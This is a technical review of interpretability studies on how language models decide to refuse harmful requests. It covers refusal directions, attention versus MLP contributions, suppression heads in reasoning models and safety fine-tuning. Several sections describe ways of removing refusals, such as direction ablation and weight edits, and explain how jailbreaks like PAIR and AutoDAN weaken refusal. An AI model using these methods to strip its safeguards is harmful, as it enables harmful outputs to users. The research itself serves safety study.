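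A related ablation weakens the claim that refusal and moral judgement are separate. Removing the judgement direction from the stream changed OLMo-3's response to 12 of the 100 requests from compliance to refusal, and none from refusal to compliance. This happened even though the judgement and refusal directions are nearly at right angles. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgement feeds into refusal or the judgement direction overlaps with some other part of the refusal mechanism.

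### Whether a narrow input makes alignment shallow

Reblitz-Richardson uses these results to explain why safety training is "shallow", meaning mainly that its effects are easy to remove. If refusal depends only on a small harm signal, a small edit can remove refusal and leave the model's moral understanding intact.

However, the edit acts on what components write, while the rank sweep concerns what the decision depends on. A model could use many facts about a request and still write the result along a single direction. Removing that direction would stop refusal just as easily, no matter how much information went into the decision.

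The explanation doesn't fit the four models well either. It fits OLMo-3, whose refusal seems to have a narrow input and disappears after the weight edit. But the same kind of edit also cut Qwen's refusals from 100% to zero, even though they depend on more than the harmfulness direction. GPT-OSS appears to rely on harm, yet no single direction removed its refusals. The best candidate reversed 4% of them, and another worked only by making the output incoherent.

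In Llama, the weight edit covered only one layer. It lowered the refusal rate only from 90% to 47.5% and reduced accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, as one might expect if refusal and moral judgement share information. But Llama's refusal is also easy to remove with a more thorough edit. In the replication of Arditi and colleagues' work on the same model, removing one direction at every layer ended nearly all refusals, although that replication doesn't show what happens to moral judgement.

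How a model learns to phrase its refusals may matter more. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) varied the number of different first tokens in the training refusals. Greater variety spread the refusal-related activations over more dimensions in the middle and late layers and made attacks that remove a single direction less effective. This suggests that uniform refusals in the training data make a model more vulnerable to these attacks, whatever the refusal decision depends on.

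"Shallow" can also mean that training adds refusal late and changes little else. The evidence from OLMo-3 is stronger for this sense. Its moral subspace was almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated it by about 40 degrees. But the final refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model, though this was still about twice the threshold for random directions.

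However, a late change need not be confined to the last layers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what models represent with what they answer when asked whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, supervised fine-tuning changed the answers. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and traced the responsible weights to the early layers. When judging negated statements, a different task, several models used information about truth that they already represented better after post-training. These tasks don't involve refusal, but they show that a gap between what a model represents and what it uses isn't specific to safety training, and that later training can narrow it.

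Whether refusal should depend on more moral content is also debatable. Part of the moral subspace comes from fables, including one about a greedy dog that loses its bone. A request to summarise that fable has a lot of moral content but is harmless, so it may be right for refusal to depend on little of that content. The problem arises when the decision doesn't depend on something that should change it, such as the user's intent. OLMo-3's low refusal rate on requests with plainly bad intentions suggests that this happens, and is better evidence of a weakness than the number of moral directions that affect refusal.

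## Attention or MLP: which layers write the refusal

In OLMo-3, the MLP layers contribute 38% of what is written towards refusal, and in Qwen3-8B the most important MLP layers move the final stream more than the gate head does. Two 2026 studies that compare attention and MLP layers directly seem to disagree. Weng and colleagues find that MLP layers write most of the refusal, while Siu and colleagues find that attention layers supply most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Both studies include Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, so the disagreement can't come only from the choice of models.

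### Reading harm and writing refusal

Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request of similar structure.

To find out how easily harm can be read from an attention or MLP update, they trained a linear probe on that update alone. If u is the vector that the update adds in layer l, the probe's estimate of the probability that the request is harmful is

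$$\hat y_l = \sigma\!\left(w_l^{\top} u_l + b_l\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They trained each probe on 70 pairs and tested it on the other 30. Its accuracy measure, AUC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For refusal, they used the token score that compares refusal openers with compliance openers. The refusal writing score (RWS) of an update is the change that it makes to that score:

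$$\mathrm{RWS}_l^{\mathrm{Attn}} = \mathrm{score}(\tilde x^{(l)}) - \mathrm{score}(x^{(l)}), \qquad \mathrm{RWS}_l^{\mathrm{MLP}} = \mathrm{score}(x^{(l+1)}) - \mathrm{score}(\tilde x^{(l)})$$

They averaged this over the harmful requests, then subtracted the average over the harmless ones:

$$\Delta\mathrm{RWS}_l = \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{l,\,\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{l,\,\text{harmless}}$$

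If an MLP layer raises the score from −1 to 3 on harmful requests and from −5 to −4 on harmless ones, its ΔRWS is the difference between the two increases, 4 − 1 = 3.

Averaged over layers, harm was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Adding the early attention updates to the residual stream also made harm easier to read from it, while adding MLP updates made little difference or made it slightly harder. This is partly due to the architecture, because an MLP layer at the last prompt position can only transform what attention has moved there.

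Refusal writing showed the opposite pattern. In all 18 instruction-tuned models, the MLP layers' ΔRWS added up to more than the attention layers' did.

### What post-training changes

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, changed how much the layers wrote towards refusal. It did not consistently make harm easier to read from the attention or MLP updates, and the base models could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

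| Measure | Attention, before → after | MLP, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which net refusal writing rose | 12 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Negative writing as a multiple of positive writing | 1.66 → 1.20 | 0.78 → 0.32 |
| Positive writing relative to control words | 0.77 → 1.63 | 1.10 → 4.20 |
| Share of positive writing in the last quarter of layers | | 23.01% → 63.86% |

To check whether the MLP layers write more of everything after post-training, Weng and colleagues replaced the refusal and compliance words with 16 control sets of other tokens and recomputed the score (third row). A ratio of 1 means a module writes no more along the refusal words than along arbitrary ones. The MLP ratio rose to 4.20, so the increase is fairly specific to refusal.

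In the last row, a base model's 23.01% is about what an even spread over the layers would give. But the prompts also differed, since only the instruction-tuned models received a chat template. In a control on six pairs, Weng and colleagues gave both versions identical plain text and measured at the same token. MLP refusal writing still rose in all six pairs, though sometimes only slightly, as in Gemma-2-9B, where the total rose from 3.7 to 4.7. The share in the last quarter of layers rose in only two pairs and fell in the other four. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen MLP writing reliably, but the move to the last layers may depend on the chat template.

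The choice of refusal words matters less. Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis in three models with four sets of words, two of which they derived from each model's own refusals and compliant answers. MLP layers wrote more than attention layers in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the largest derived set, where attention layers wrote more (7.73, compared with 7.16 for MLP layers).

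In six Qwen models that can reason before they answer, harm stayed readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle than at the start and end. The MLP layers did little refusal writing at three points within the reasoning, but the median jumped to 16.76 just before the answer. With reasoning off, the median at that position was 13.94.

The model may make the decision before this jump. The score is based on words that open an answer, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", and a model in the middle of its reasoning is unlikely to predict either. It could already have written "this request is harmful, so I should decline" without raising the score. The derived word sets have the same limitation, because they also come from the first eight tokens of answers.

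### Cutting the path from attention to the MLPs

A probe and a writing score can't show that the MLP layers depend on what attention delivers. Weng and colleagues tested this link by path cutting, which compares three runs:

1. Run the model normally on one request of a pair and record the final refusal score, S_clean.
2. Run it again, but replace the output of several attention layers at the last prompt position with their output on the paired request. Record S_patch.
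3. Repeat the second run, but also reset several later MLP layers to their output from the first run. Record S_cut.

The blocked share is the part of the patch's effect that resetting the MLP layers removes:

$$\text{blocked share} = \frac{S_{\text{patch}} - S_{\text{cut}}}{S_{\text{patch}} - S_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the patch raises the score from −6 to −2 and the reset then lowers it to −5, the reset has removed 3 of the 4 points gained, so the blocked share is 3/4. For models with reasoning switched on, the interventions were made immediately before the answer.

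Weng and colleagues controlled for the possibility that resetting any later layer blocks the effect. They chose layers on 50 pairs and, on the other 50, reset either the MLP output or the attention output in the same later layers. The table gives the share blocked by each reset for four models with reasoning switched off.

| Model | MLP reset, harmful output into harmless run | MLP reset, harmless output into harmful run | Control, MLP reset | Control, attention reset |
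|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | Patch had no clear effect | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 69% | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82% | 87% | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 11% | | |

In the first three models, much of attention's effect on the refusal score passes through later MLP layers, and the MLP reset blocked more of the patch's effect than the attention reset did. A negative share means that resetting the attention layers made the patch's effect larger. In Llama and Qwen3-8B, those layers must have been counteracting the patch, much as some later heads in GPT-2 small compensate for an ablated head.

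Llama's result depends heavily on the choice of layers. With all 100 pairs, Weng and colleagues' method selected MLP layers 14 to 18. With 50 pairs, it selected layers 22 and 23, and the blocked share fell from 64% to 26.5%.

The small blocked shares in Qwen3.5-9B show that the route through the MLP layers isn't equally important in every model. Most of this model's attention layers, including the one patched here, use DeltaNet, a mechanism that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing the current token with each of them. DeltaNet might explain the small shares, but Weng and colleagues didn't isolate it as the cause.

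The generated answers mostly match the scores. In Gemma 4 12B, the patch raised the number of refusals on 100 harmless requests from 14 to 58, and resetting the MLP layers lowered it to 16. In Qwen3-8B, the counts were 11, 39 and 14. Qwen3.5-9B refused 29 of the harmless requests with or without the patch. In all the models, the patch had little effect on answers given after reasoning, probably because it leaves the reasoning text in place and that text already points towards an answer.

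Another control, which reset random MLP layers after the patched attention layers, fits less well with the idea that the last layers contribute most to the refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the randomly chosen layers were 32, 33 and 35, all in the last quarter of the 36-layer network. Resetting them blocked only 30% of the effect, compared with 65% to 69% for layers 21 to 23. The selected layers in Llama and Gemma also come before the last quarter. So the path-cutting results mostly concern MLP layers in the middle and upper-middle of the network, while the refusal writing score attributes most of the refusal to the last ones. This would make sense if the last MLP layers largely convert a signal from earlier MLP layers into refusal words, because resetting the earlier layers would then also deprive the later ones of their input.

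### Weak recognition and weak writing in failed refusals

Separating reading harm from writing refusal also helps describe jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues averaged the attention probes into a perception score and the MLP writing scores into a decision score, then compared four attacks in three models. Requests rewritten as harmless-looking tasks, such as code completion, had the lowest perception scores and fairly low decision scores. Two other automated attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, had higher perception scores but still had low decision scores. These two attacks seem to weaken the later steps more than the recognition of harm.

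To test whether the two scores carry different information, Weng and colleagues used them to choose whether to add a reminder to each request before the model answers, and whether it should emphasise safety, helpfulness or both. They tested eight models on successful jailbreaks, harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, and ordinary harmless requests. The average error rate over these three groups was 38.1% with only the attention scores, 35.0% with only the MLP scores and 30.3% with both. Adding a safety reminder to every request gave 39.5%. When each kind of score was averaged across layers, using both gave an error rate of 39.3%, so much of the gain from combining them depends on keeping the layers' values separate.

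### A direction that attention and MLP layers assemble together

Siu and colleagues start from a refusal direction in the middle of the network and ask which earlier components write it. In each of four models, they chose the layer whose direction stopped refusal most effectively when removed from the residual stream. The candidate components are the embedding and every attention and MLP layer before the chosen layer.

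They then removed the direction from the candidates' outputs instead of from the stream, and looked for a small set of components that still gave nearly the full effect:

1. Begin by intervening on every candidate.
2. Drop candidates one at a time, always the one that matters least for reducing the stream's projection onto the direction, and stop when less than 95% of the reduction would remain.
3. Continue dropping candidates, but now judge each by the harmful compliance rate, and stop when dropping any other would lower that rate by more than 5 percentage points.

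They also tested the complement, which means removing the direction only from the components that the search had excluded. The table gives both results.

| Model | Layer of the direction | Attention layers selected | MLP layers selected | Share of candidates | Share of full effect | Harmful compliance, excluded components only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 26 | 5 | 8 | 48% | 88% | 1.6% |
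| Phi-4-mini | 14 of 32 | 2 | 9 | 38% | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 17 of 40 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19 of 36 | 4 | 7 | 28% | 91% | 34.6% |

Siu and colleagues call the selected sets sufficient because intervening on them is enough to stop most refusals. This is evidence that the components are necessary as a group, but it doesn't show that they could produce a refusal on their own.

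The complement test supports the selection in Gemma and Phi, where removing the direction from the excluded components left almost every refusal in place. In Mistral and Qwen3-4B, the same removal did have an effect, so the selected components are not the only ones that write the direction.

The selected components supply only 50% to 63% of the direction, so the components that the search dropped must write the rest. Even a complement result near zero is consistent with this, because removing only the dropped components' contributions could leave the model above its refusal threshold.

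The exact membership of each set is somewhat arbitrary. At the start of the behavioural search, dropping any single component made almost no difference, and many later steps were close to ties. When Siu and colleagues broke ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every run, and 3 to 9 others appeared in only some. In their figures, lowering the 95% cutoff to 90% reduced the compliance rate from 0.92 to 0.74 in Phi-4-mini and from 0.89 to 0.69 in Qwen3-4B, although they describe the results as stable across search thresholds, with compliance varying by about five points.

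In all four models, attention layers made the largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. MLP contributions were smaller and spread over more layers. On harmless requests, several attention layers wrote almost nothing along the direction or wrote against it.

But most of the selected components are MLP layers, 32 out of 45 across the four models. Like the MLP in the made-up example at the start, they generally write towards refusal on both kinds of request, and refusal may depend on that contribution. In Qwen3-4B, two selected MLP layers write less towards refusal on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Leaving either out of the intervention still lowers harmful compliance by about 10 percentage points.

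Intervening on fewer components also did less damage in some cases. In Phi-4-mini, removing the direction from every earlier attention and MLP layer cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 22.4 percentage points. Removing it only from the selected set, and only along its largest coordinates, cut accuracy by 2.0 points. In the other three models, neither intervention cut accuracy by more than 1.6 points.

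The claim that refusal also uses few coordinates is weaker. Siu and colleagues kept the largest coordinates of the direction until they accounted for 95% of its squared length. This took 51% to 54% of the coordinates and preserved nearly all of the effect. But a vector with random, normally distributed entries would need about 55% of its coordinates to reach 95%, so the refusal direction is hardly sparser than a random one. In their main control, they rotated the direction at random, and the intervention almost stopped working. This rotation produces a random direction, which would probably fail however many coordinates it used.

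### How both results can hold

The two studies measure different things at different depths. Siu and colleagues stop at a layer between 43% and 53% of the way through each network, so their analysis excludes every MLP layer in the last quarter, where Weng and colleagues find 63.86% of the positive MLP writing. Attention could supply most of the contrast along the middle-layer direction, with later MLP layers supplying most of the push towards words such as "Sorry".

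The measures also combine layers differently. Weng and colleagues add up the contributions of all the layers of each kind, whereas the other study's claim that attention dominates rests on the largest individual contributions. If two attention layers each contribute 0.15 of the direction and eight MLP layers each contribute 0.05, the largest individual contributions come from attention, but the MLP total is larger (0.40 versus 0.30). Some of the disagreement might therefore remain even if both studies used the same direction.

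Together, the results suggest that attention brings harm information to the last prompt position, attention and MLP layers in the middle of the network then build a refusal direction from it, and late MLP layers turn that direction into the first words of a refusal. Path cutting supports the step from attention to MLP layers in three models.

Neither study tests whether the late MLP layers depend on the middle-layer direction. Researchers could remove that direction from the selected attention outputs in Qwen3-4B and measure how much this reduces the refusal written by its last nine MLP layers. If the reduction is small, the two studies have probably found separate contributions to refusal. Researchers could also apply both measures to the same layers to see how much of the disagreement comes from depth and how much from measuring refusal with a direction in one study and a set of words in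 the other.

### An expert layer that attention opposes

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (August 2026) gives a more complicated picture of the final layers. It studies Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. In every layer except the first, 128 small MLPs called experts replace the single MLP. The model sends each token through six of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

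The direction that represents harm is nearly the same in every language at layer 11, with cosines of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those and English. The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal is almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer, and its length grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The experts that respond to harm also become more specific to each language. The sets for English and an Indian language overlap by 0.43 at layer 11 (1 would mean identical sets) but by only 0.03 at layer 18. The researchers suggest that this could explain why the model sometimes recognises harm in one of these languages but still complies.

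One experiment multiplied each component's output by the gradient of the refusal score with respect to that output, to find which components write the refusal. The last expert layer scored +9.5, the attention layer immediately before it scored −8.9, and all other components scored near zero. The expert layer seems to write the refusal, and that attention layer seems to counteract it.

Some of this opposition may come from the method, though. If the model normalises its final stream, multiplying the whole stream by a constant c doesn't change the refusal score f. The gradient therefore has no component along the stream, and the contributions of all the writes w_k must cancel:

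$$f(cx) = f(x) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \nabla f(x)\cdot x = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \sum_k \nabla f(x)\cdot w_k = 0$$

A large positive score for the last expert layer therefore requires an equally large negative total for everything written before it. The method can still show which earlier component accounts for the negative total, but the total is not evidence that earlier components suppress refusal. The same caution applies to the paper's second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the leading writer scored +10.2 and the leading opposer −10.2.

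The interventions are better evidence. The table shows for how many harmful requests the model switched from complying to refusing, and how much worse it became at predicting ordinary text (relative perplexity, where 1 means no change).

| Change in Sarvam-30B | Requests changed to refusal | Perplexity, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the last attention layer's output | 54% | 1.09 |
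| Reduce it to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the last expert layer's output | 50%, from 6 requests | 2.16 |
| Triple the shared expert's output | 0% | 23.7 |
| Ablate the four leading attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the layer's attention output produced many refusals with little damage, and the model refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Reducing the output further produced fewer refusals and did more damage, so the layer doesn't simply suppress refusals. Ablating four of its heads had no effect, and neither did a more limited edit of eight, which is another sign that a layer can matter when no small set of its heads does. The head results are uncertain because most answers in those tests ended before the model had clearly refused or complied.

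The results from Sarvam-30B match Weng and colleagues' findings on where the refusal words come from. In their instruction-tuned models, too, attention wrote more against refusal than towards it overall, by a ratio of 1.20 to 1. This is consistent with the finding that attention supplies much of the harm contrast in the middle layers, because attention layers can have different effects at different depths.

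### Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety

Chat models also decline questions they can't answer, and can use much the same wording as when they decline a harmful request. Son, Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026), using three chat models and three further-trained versions of them. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on matching topics. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unknowable, such as the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another makes a similar request that would be harmful or invade someone's privacy. Each of these two prompts has a similarly worded control that the model should answer.

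Son and colleagues compared refusals from ignorance with safety refusals. For each kind, they computed the average difference between the refused prompts and their controls at the last prompt position. The two directions were most alike between a quarter and half of the way through the network, where their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79. The refusal is therefore similar at that point whether the reason is ignorance or harm. They report that the differences appear mainly in the upper layers, where refusals from ignorance align with representations of uncertainty and knowledge, and safety refusals align with representations of safety and policy. They call this sequence "commit-then-specify".

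They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common axis. This isn't separate evidence, because they define the axis as the one midway between the two directions. The share is then just the cosine of half the angle between them:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.70}{2}} \approx 0.92, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.79}{2}} \approx 0.95$$

A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on refusals from ignorance detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues conclude that the safety direction contains more of the shared signal. However, a probe's accuracy depends on its threshold as well as its direction, so a general shift in activations between the two kinds of prompt could explain part of the gap.

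The results suggest that the middle-layer direction may represent refusal in general and not just harm. If so, the attention layers that separate harmful from harmless requests contribute to a signal that other reasons for declining can also activate. But Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models had refused or answered as intended. The models therefore refused every prompt in the set that called for refusal, so the direction could represent either that a prompt calls for refusal or that the model will refuse it. They also measured the whole residual stream, so it remains unclear whether attention or MLP layers write the part shared by different kinds of refusal.

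### Refusal without attention heads

Some language models have no attention heads, and they also refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* studies Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Instead of looking back at every earlier token, each layer maintains a hidden state and updates it one token at a time:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

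Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, h_t is the hidden state and y_t is the output. The layer computes the step size Δ_t and the matrices B_t and C_t from the current token, while A and D stay fixed after training. A larger step size lets the current token change the hidden state more and makes older information fade faster. Information about a harmful word can reach the last prompt position only through the hidden state.

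The researchers trained linear probes on each part of this computation and tested them on harmful and harmless prompts with matching structure and length. On these prompts, a probe that used only surface features did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54.

| Part of the layer | AUC for harm |
|---|---|
| Step size Δ | 0.95 |
| Input matrix B | 0.79 |
| Output matrix C | 0.78 |
| Layer output | 0.99 |

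Harm was easiest to read from the layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. It was almost as easy to read from the step size, but the researchers treat the step size as a place where harm is visible, not as the part that controls refusal.

To test whether Falcon-Mamba represents refusal in the same way as a transformer, they fitted a map between the two models' activations on the same prompts and used it to transfer the transformer's refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba. Removing the transferred direction made Falcon-Mamba answer harmful requests about as often as removing its own direction did, while removing a random direction had much less effect.

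A harm probe also transferred to Falcon-Mamba when the researchers restricted the map between the two models to a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. On a difficult held-out category of harm, the transferred probe reached an AUC of 0.75, close to the 0.78 of Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The paper concludes that the two models share the representation. But a rotation can carry any single direction onto any other, so matching one harm direction is little evidence that the rest of the models' representations match. The result on the held-out category is stronger evidence because the fit included no examples from that category.

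The paper also reports that a refusal direction works for steering when estimated from a layer's new output but fails when estimated from the accumulated stream. This is hard to reconcile with the work of Arditi and colleagues, whose directions came from the accumulated stream and worked in 13 transformers. The results may differ because the researchers added the direction at different strengths or layers, both of which affect whether the output stays coherent.

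In the two transformers that the paper tested, the MLP output gave a direction as usable as the one from the attention output. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, has no separate MLP layers. Refusal in general therefore can't require a division of labour between attention and MLP layers. A model must bring information about the request to the position where it starts its answer and turn that information into a refusal, but in a state-space model the same kind of layer does both.

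## Reasoning models: heads that write against refusal before the answer

A reasoning model writes reasoning before it answers. A closing marker, usually with a line break or two, ends the reasoning, and the model predicts the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens. Like those of a chat template, these tokens are nearly identical in every conversation, so attention heads must bring them any information about the request. The heads can attend to the request and also to the hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning that the model wrote.

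That text can affect the decision too. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its much larger R1. They found that its refusals depend on both its activations and its written reasoning, so changing the activations has less effect when the text stays fixed. Rewriting the reasoning could also reverse GPT-OSS's decisions.

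### A refusal score that drops as the reasoning closes

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a linear probe to track refusal through the reasoning. They gave each model a request, its reasoning and the closing tokens, and recorded the last layer's residual stream at the final token. They trained the probe on 256 such examples to estimate the probability of a refusal. The refused requests came from AdvBench, and the answered ones were harmless questions from a general chat dataset. The probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly. They then applied it to every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning and called its output the refusal score.

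In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose gradually, levelled off and then fell abruptly at the last few tokens. Yin and colleagues call this fall the "refusal cliff". Before the fall, the score was about as high as in safer models of the same family. The fall was larger in deeper layers. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which refuse more reliably, showed little or no fall.

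When Yin and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short by inserting the closing marker early, the score fell less and the models refused more often.

Like the refusal direction, the probe may confuse harm with refusal, because every refused example in its training data was harmful and every answered one was harmless. A high score in the middle of the reasoning could therefore reflect a representation of harm rather than a decision to refuse. The probe was also trained only on the final token, so its score may mean something else at other positions. The score is easier to interpret at the closing tokens, where it falls even though the request is as harmful as before, so it can't be measuring harm alone.

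The high level during the reasoning may therefore reflect recognised harm, while the fall at the end may reflect a weak push towards refusal. Even on this reading, the model represents the harm while it reasons.

### Scoring each head with the probe

To find out which heads cause the fall, Yin and colleagues took what each head h in layer i adds to the stream at the position of the fall, set every other head's output to zero and passed the result through the probe, leaving out the last step, which turns the output into a probability:

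$$s_{i,h} = w^{\top} \Delta h_{i,h} + b$$

Here w holds the probe's weights and b is a constant. This is direct attribution, with w in place of the refusal direction. Most heads had unremarkable scores, but a small fraction, mainly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Yin and colleagues named them Refusal Suppression Heads.

Such heads could outweigh a strong refusal signal. Suppose the rest of the stream gives the probe a total of 2, which corresponds to a refusal probability of 88%. If the suppressing heads add −3, the total falls to −1 and the probability to 27%, even though the writes in favour of refusal haven't changed.

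Yin and colleagues describe a score near 1 as promoting refusal and a score near 0 as suppressing it, but the score isn't a probability and can fall outside that range. A head that writes nothing scores b, so b is the neutral value. Because b is the same for every head, it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula also doesn't subtract what the head writes on harmless requests, so a head that writes against refusal on every request would count as a suppressor too.

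A low score doesn't show that a head causes compliance, because the model may make little use of the probe's direction, as with the first moral direction in OLMo-3. The score would also miss a head like the gate in Qwen3-8B.

In reasoning models, a head may also get a low score only because it copies a decision the model has already written. If the model wrote "I will explain the steps" near the end of its reasoning, a head that copied this conclusion to the closing tokens would be writing towards compliance, and would score low for that reason. The effect of cutting the reasoning short fits copying as well as it fits suppression.

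### What happens without these heads

Yin and colleagues tested the heads by setting their outputs to zero. Ablating the 10% of heads with the lowest scores more than doubled the refusal score. Ablating 3% lowered the harmful compliance rate to below 10%. Without intervention, two of the distilled models complied with 31% to 32% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The paper is inconsistent about what the percentages of heads are based on, but the method suggests all heads, which would make 3% about 31 of the 1,024 heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

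The ablation answers the main objection to the probe score, because it measures what the model does. Self-repair, which Yin and colleagues list among the method's limits, would tend to hide an effect, so it is an unlikely explanation for one this large. But several other features of the test make it hard to attribute the effect to what these heads write at the closing tokens:

- The formula for the ablation applies to every position. Removing the heads could therefore change the reasoning itself, and the new text could lead to a refusal.
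- Yin and colleagues rescaled the output after the ablation to keep its length stable. If removing some heads shortens a layer's output by 20%, restoring the length multiplies every remaining write by 1.25, including those that favour refusal.
- They report no comparison with the same number of random heads.
- The judge, Llama Guard 4, checks whether an answer is harmful. An incoherent answer would lower the compliance rate as much as a refusal would.

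Removing heads could make the model incoherent. Yin and colleagues tested generated answers with only 1% and 3% of heads removed, because removing more can make generation collapse. The doubled refusal score comes from removing 10% of heads, and they did not generate answers at that level.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports an ablation experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model. The model almost never refuses when prompted for the letter of the right answer to hazardous multiple-choice questions. Ablating ten heads that write the answer letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised a measure of refusal probability from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little.

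Because probabilities add up to one, making the letter less likely would make refusal somewhat more likely in any case. But if the freed probability had spread proportionally over all other tokens, refusal would have reached only about 0.012. The letter heads therefore seem to suppress refusal by more than competition for the next token would explain. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B, and a refusal probability of 0.05 is still low.

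### Choosing training examples by the size of the drop

If a model already recognises harm and only fails to act on it, a little training might be enough to repair it. Yin and colleagues built a method for choosing training data, Cliff-as-a-Judge, on this idea. For each example, they subtracted the final refusal score I′ from the level I that the score had reached during the reasoning:

$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I'$$

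An example whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 has a misalignment score of 0.7. They chose the 700 examples with the largest misalignment scores from 40,000 in the WildJailbreak training set and fine-tuned two distilled models on them. The table compares the results with those from training on all the data and on sets selected by keyword rules or a language model. Each cell gives the result for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

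| Training data | Examples | Harmful compliance, JailbreakBench | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| All | 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0%, 2.5% | 5.2%, 2.4% | 40.8%, 43.4% |
| Language model as judge | 5,616 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
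| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

The method gives most of the safety gain with under 2% of the data, though compliance stays a few points higher than after training on the full set. The models also keep slightly more of their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This may be due more to the smaller number of updates than to the choice of examples. With four examples per update and one pass over the data, training takes 175 updates on 700 examples and 10,000 on the full set.

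The reported results don't include a run on 700 randomly chosen examples, so it isn't clear how much the selection contributes. Small sets chosen in other ways can also work. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models in *First Token Matters* with STAR-1, which uses about 1,000 examples and doesn't measure the drop. Harmful compliance on AdvBench fell from 35.0% and 50.3% to zero in both models. This supports the idea that the models need little training to refuse, but not the claim that the size of the drop identifies the best examples.

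### A fall at the first token of the reasoning

*First Token Matters* also finds a drop in refusal at the start of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues compared three distilled models with instruction-tuned models from the same families. They took refusal vectors from safety-related heads in each instruction-tuned model, then projected the residual streams of that model and its distilled counterpart onto them, averaging over all layers. The two projections were fairly similar while the models read a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the distilled model's projection dropped sharply while the instruction-tuned model's stayed high.

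Some of this gap may come from the words each model starts with. Distilled models usually begin their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", whereas an instruction-tuned model that refuses starts with the refusal itself. Distilled models also tend to begin with these words when they eventually refuse, so the early fall doesn't determine whether they refuse.

How the reasoning begins does matter, however. Yang and colleagues made two models begin their reasoning in different ways and measured their compliance with StrongReject, another set of harmful requests. They also trained the embedding of one new token to encourage safe answers.

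| Intervention | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| One safety-related token, such as "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Eight-token sentence about safety | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal direction added at the first token | 15.0% | 7.4% |
| Trained token at the start of the reasoning | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Trained token before the user's prompt | 64.9% | 41.9% |

The last two rows use the same training data and settings, so the position of the token makes a large difference. But a different beginning also changes the reasoning that follows, so these results can't separate that effect from the effect on the refusal signal. The trained token also raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's error rate on XSTest from 13.2% to 37.2%, probably because the model refused more harmless questions.

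The early fall is compatible with the fall at the end of reasoning that Yin and colleagues found in two of the same models. Their refusal score rises gradually before it levels off, so refusal could be weak when the reasoning starts, recover as the model considers the request, and weaken again at the end. But the studies use different measures, and neither study applies both measures to the same answers.

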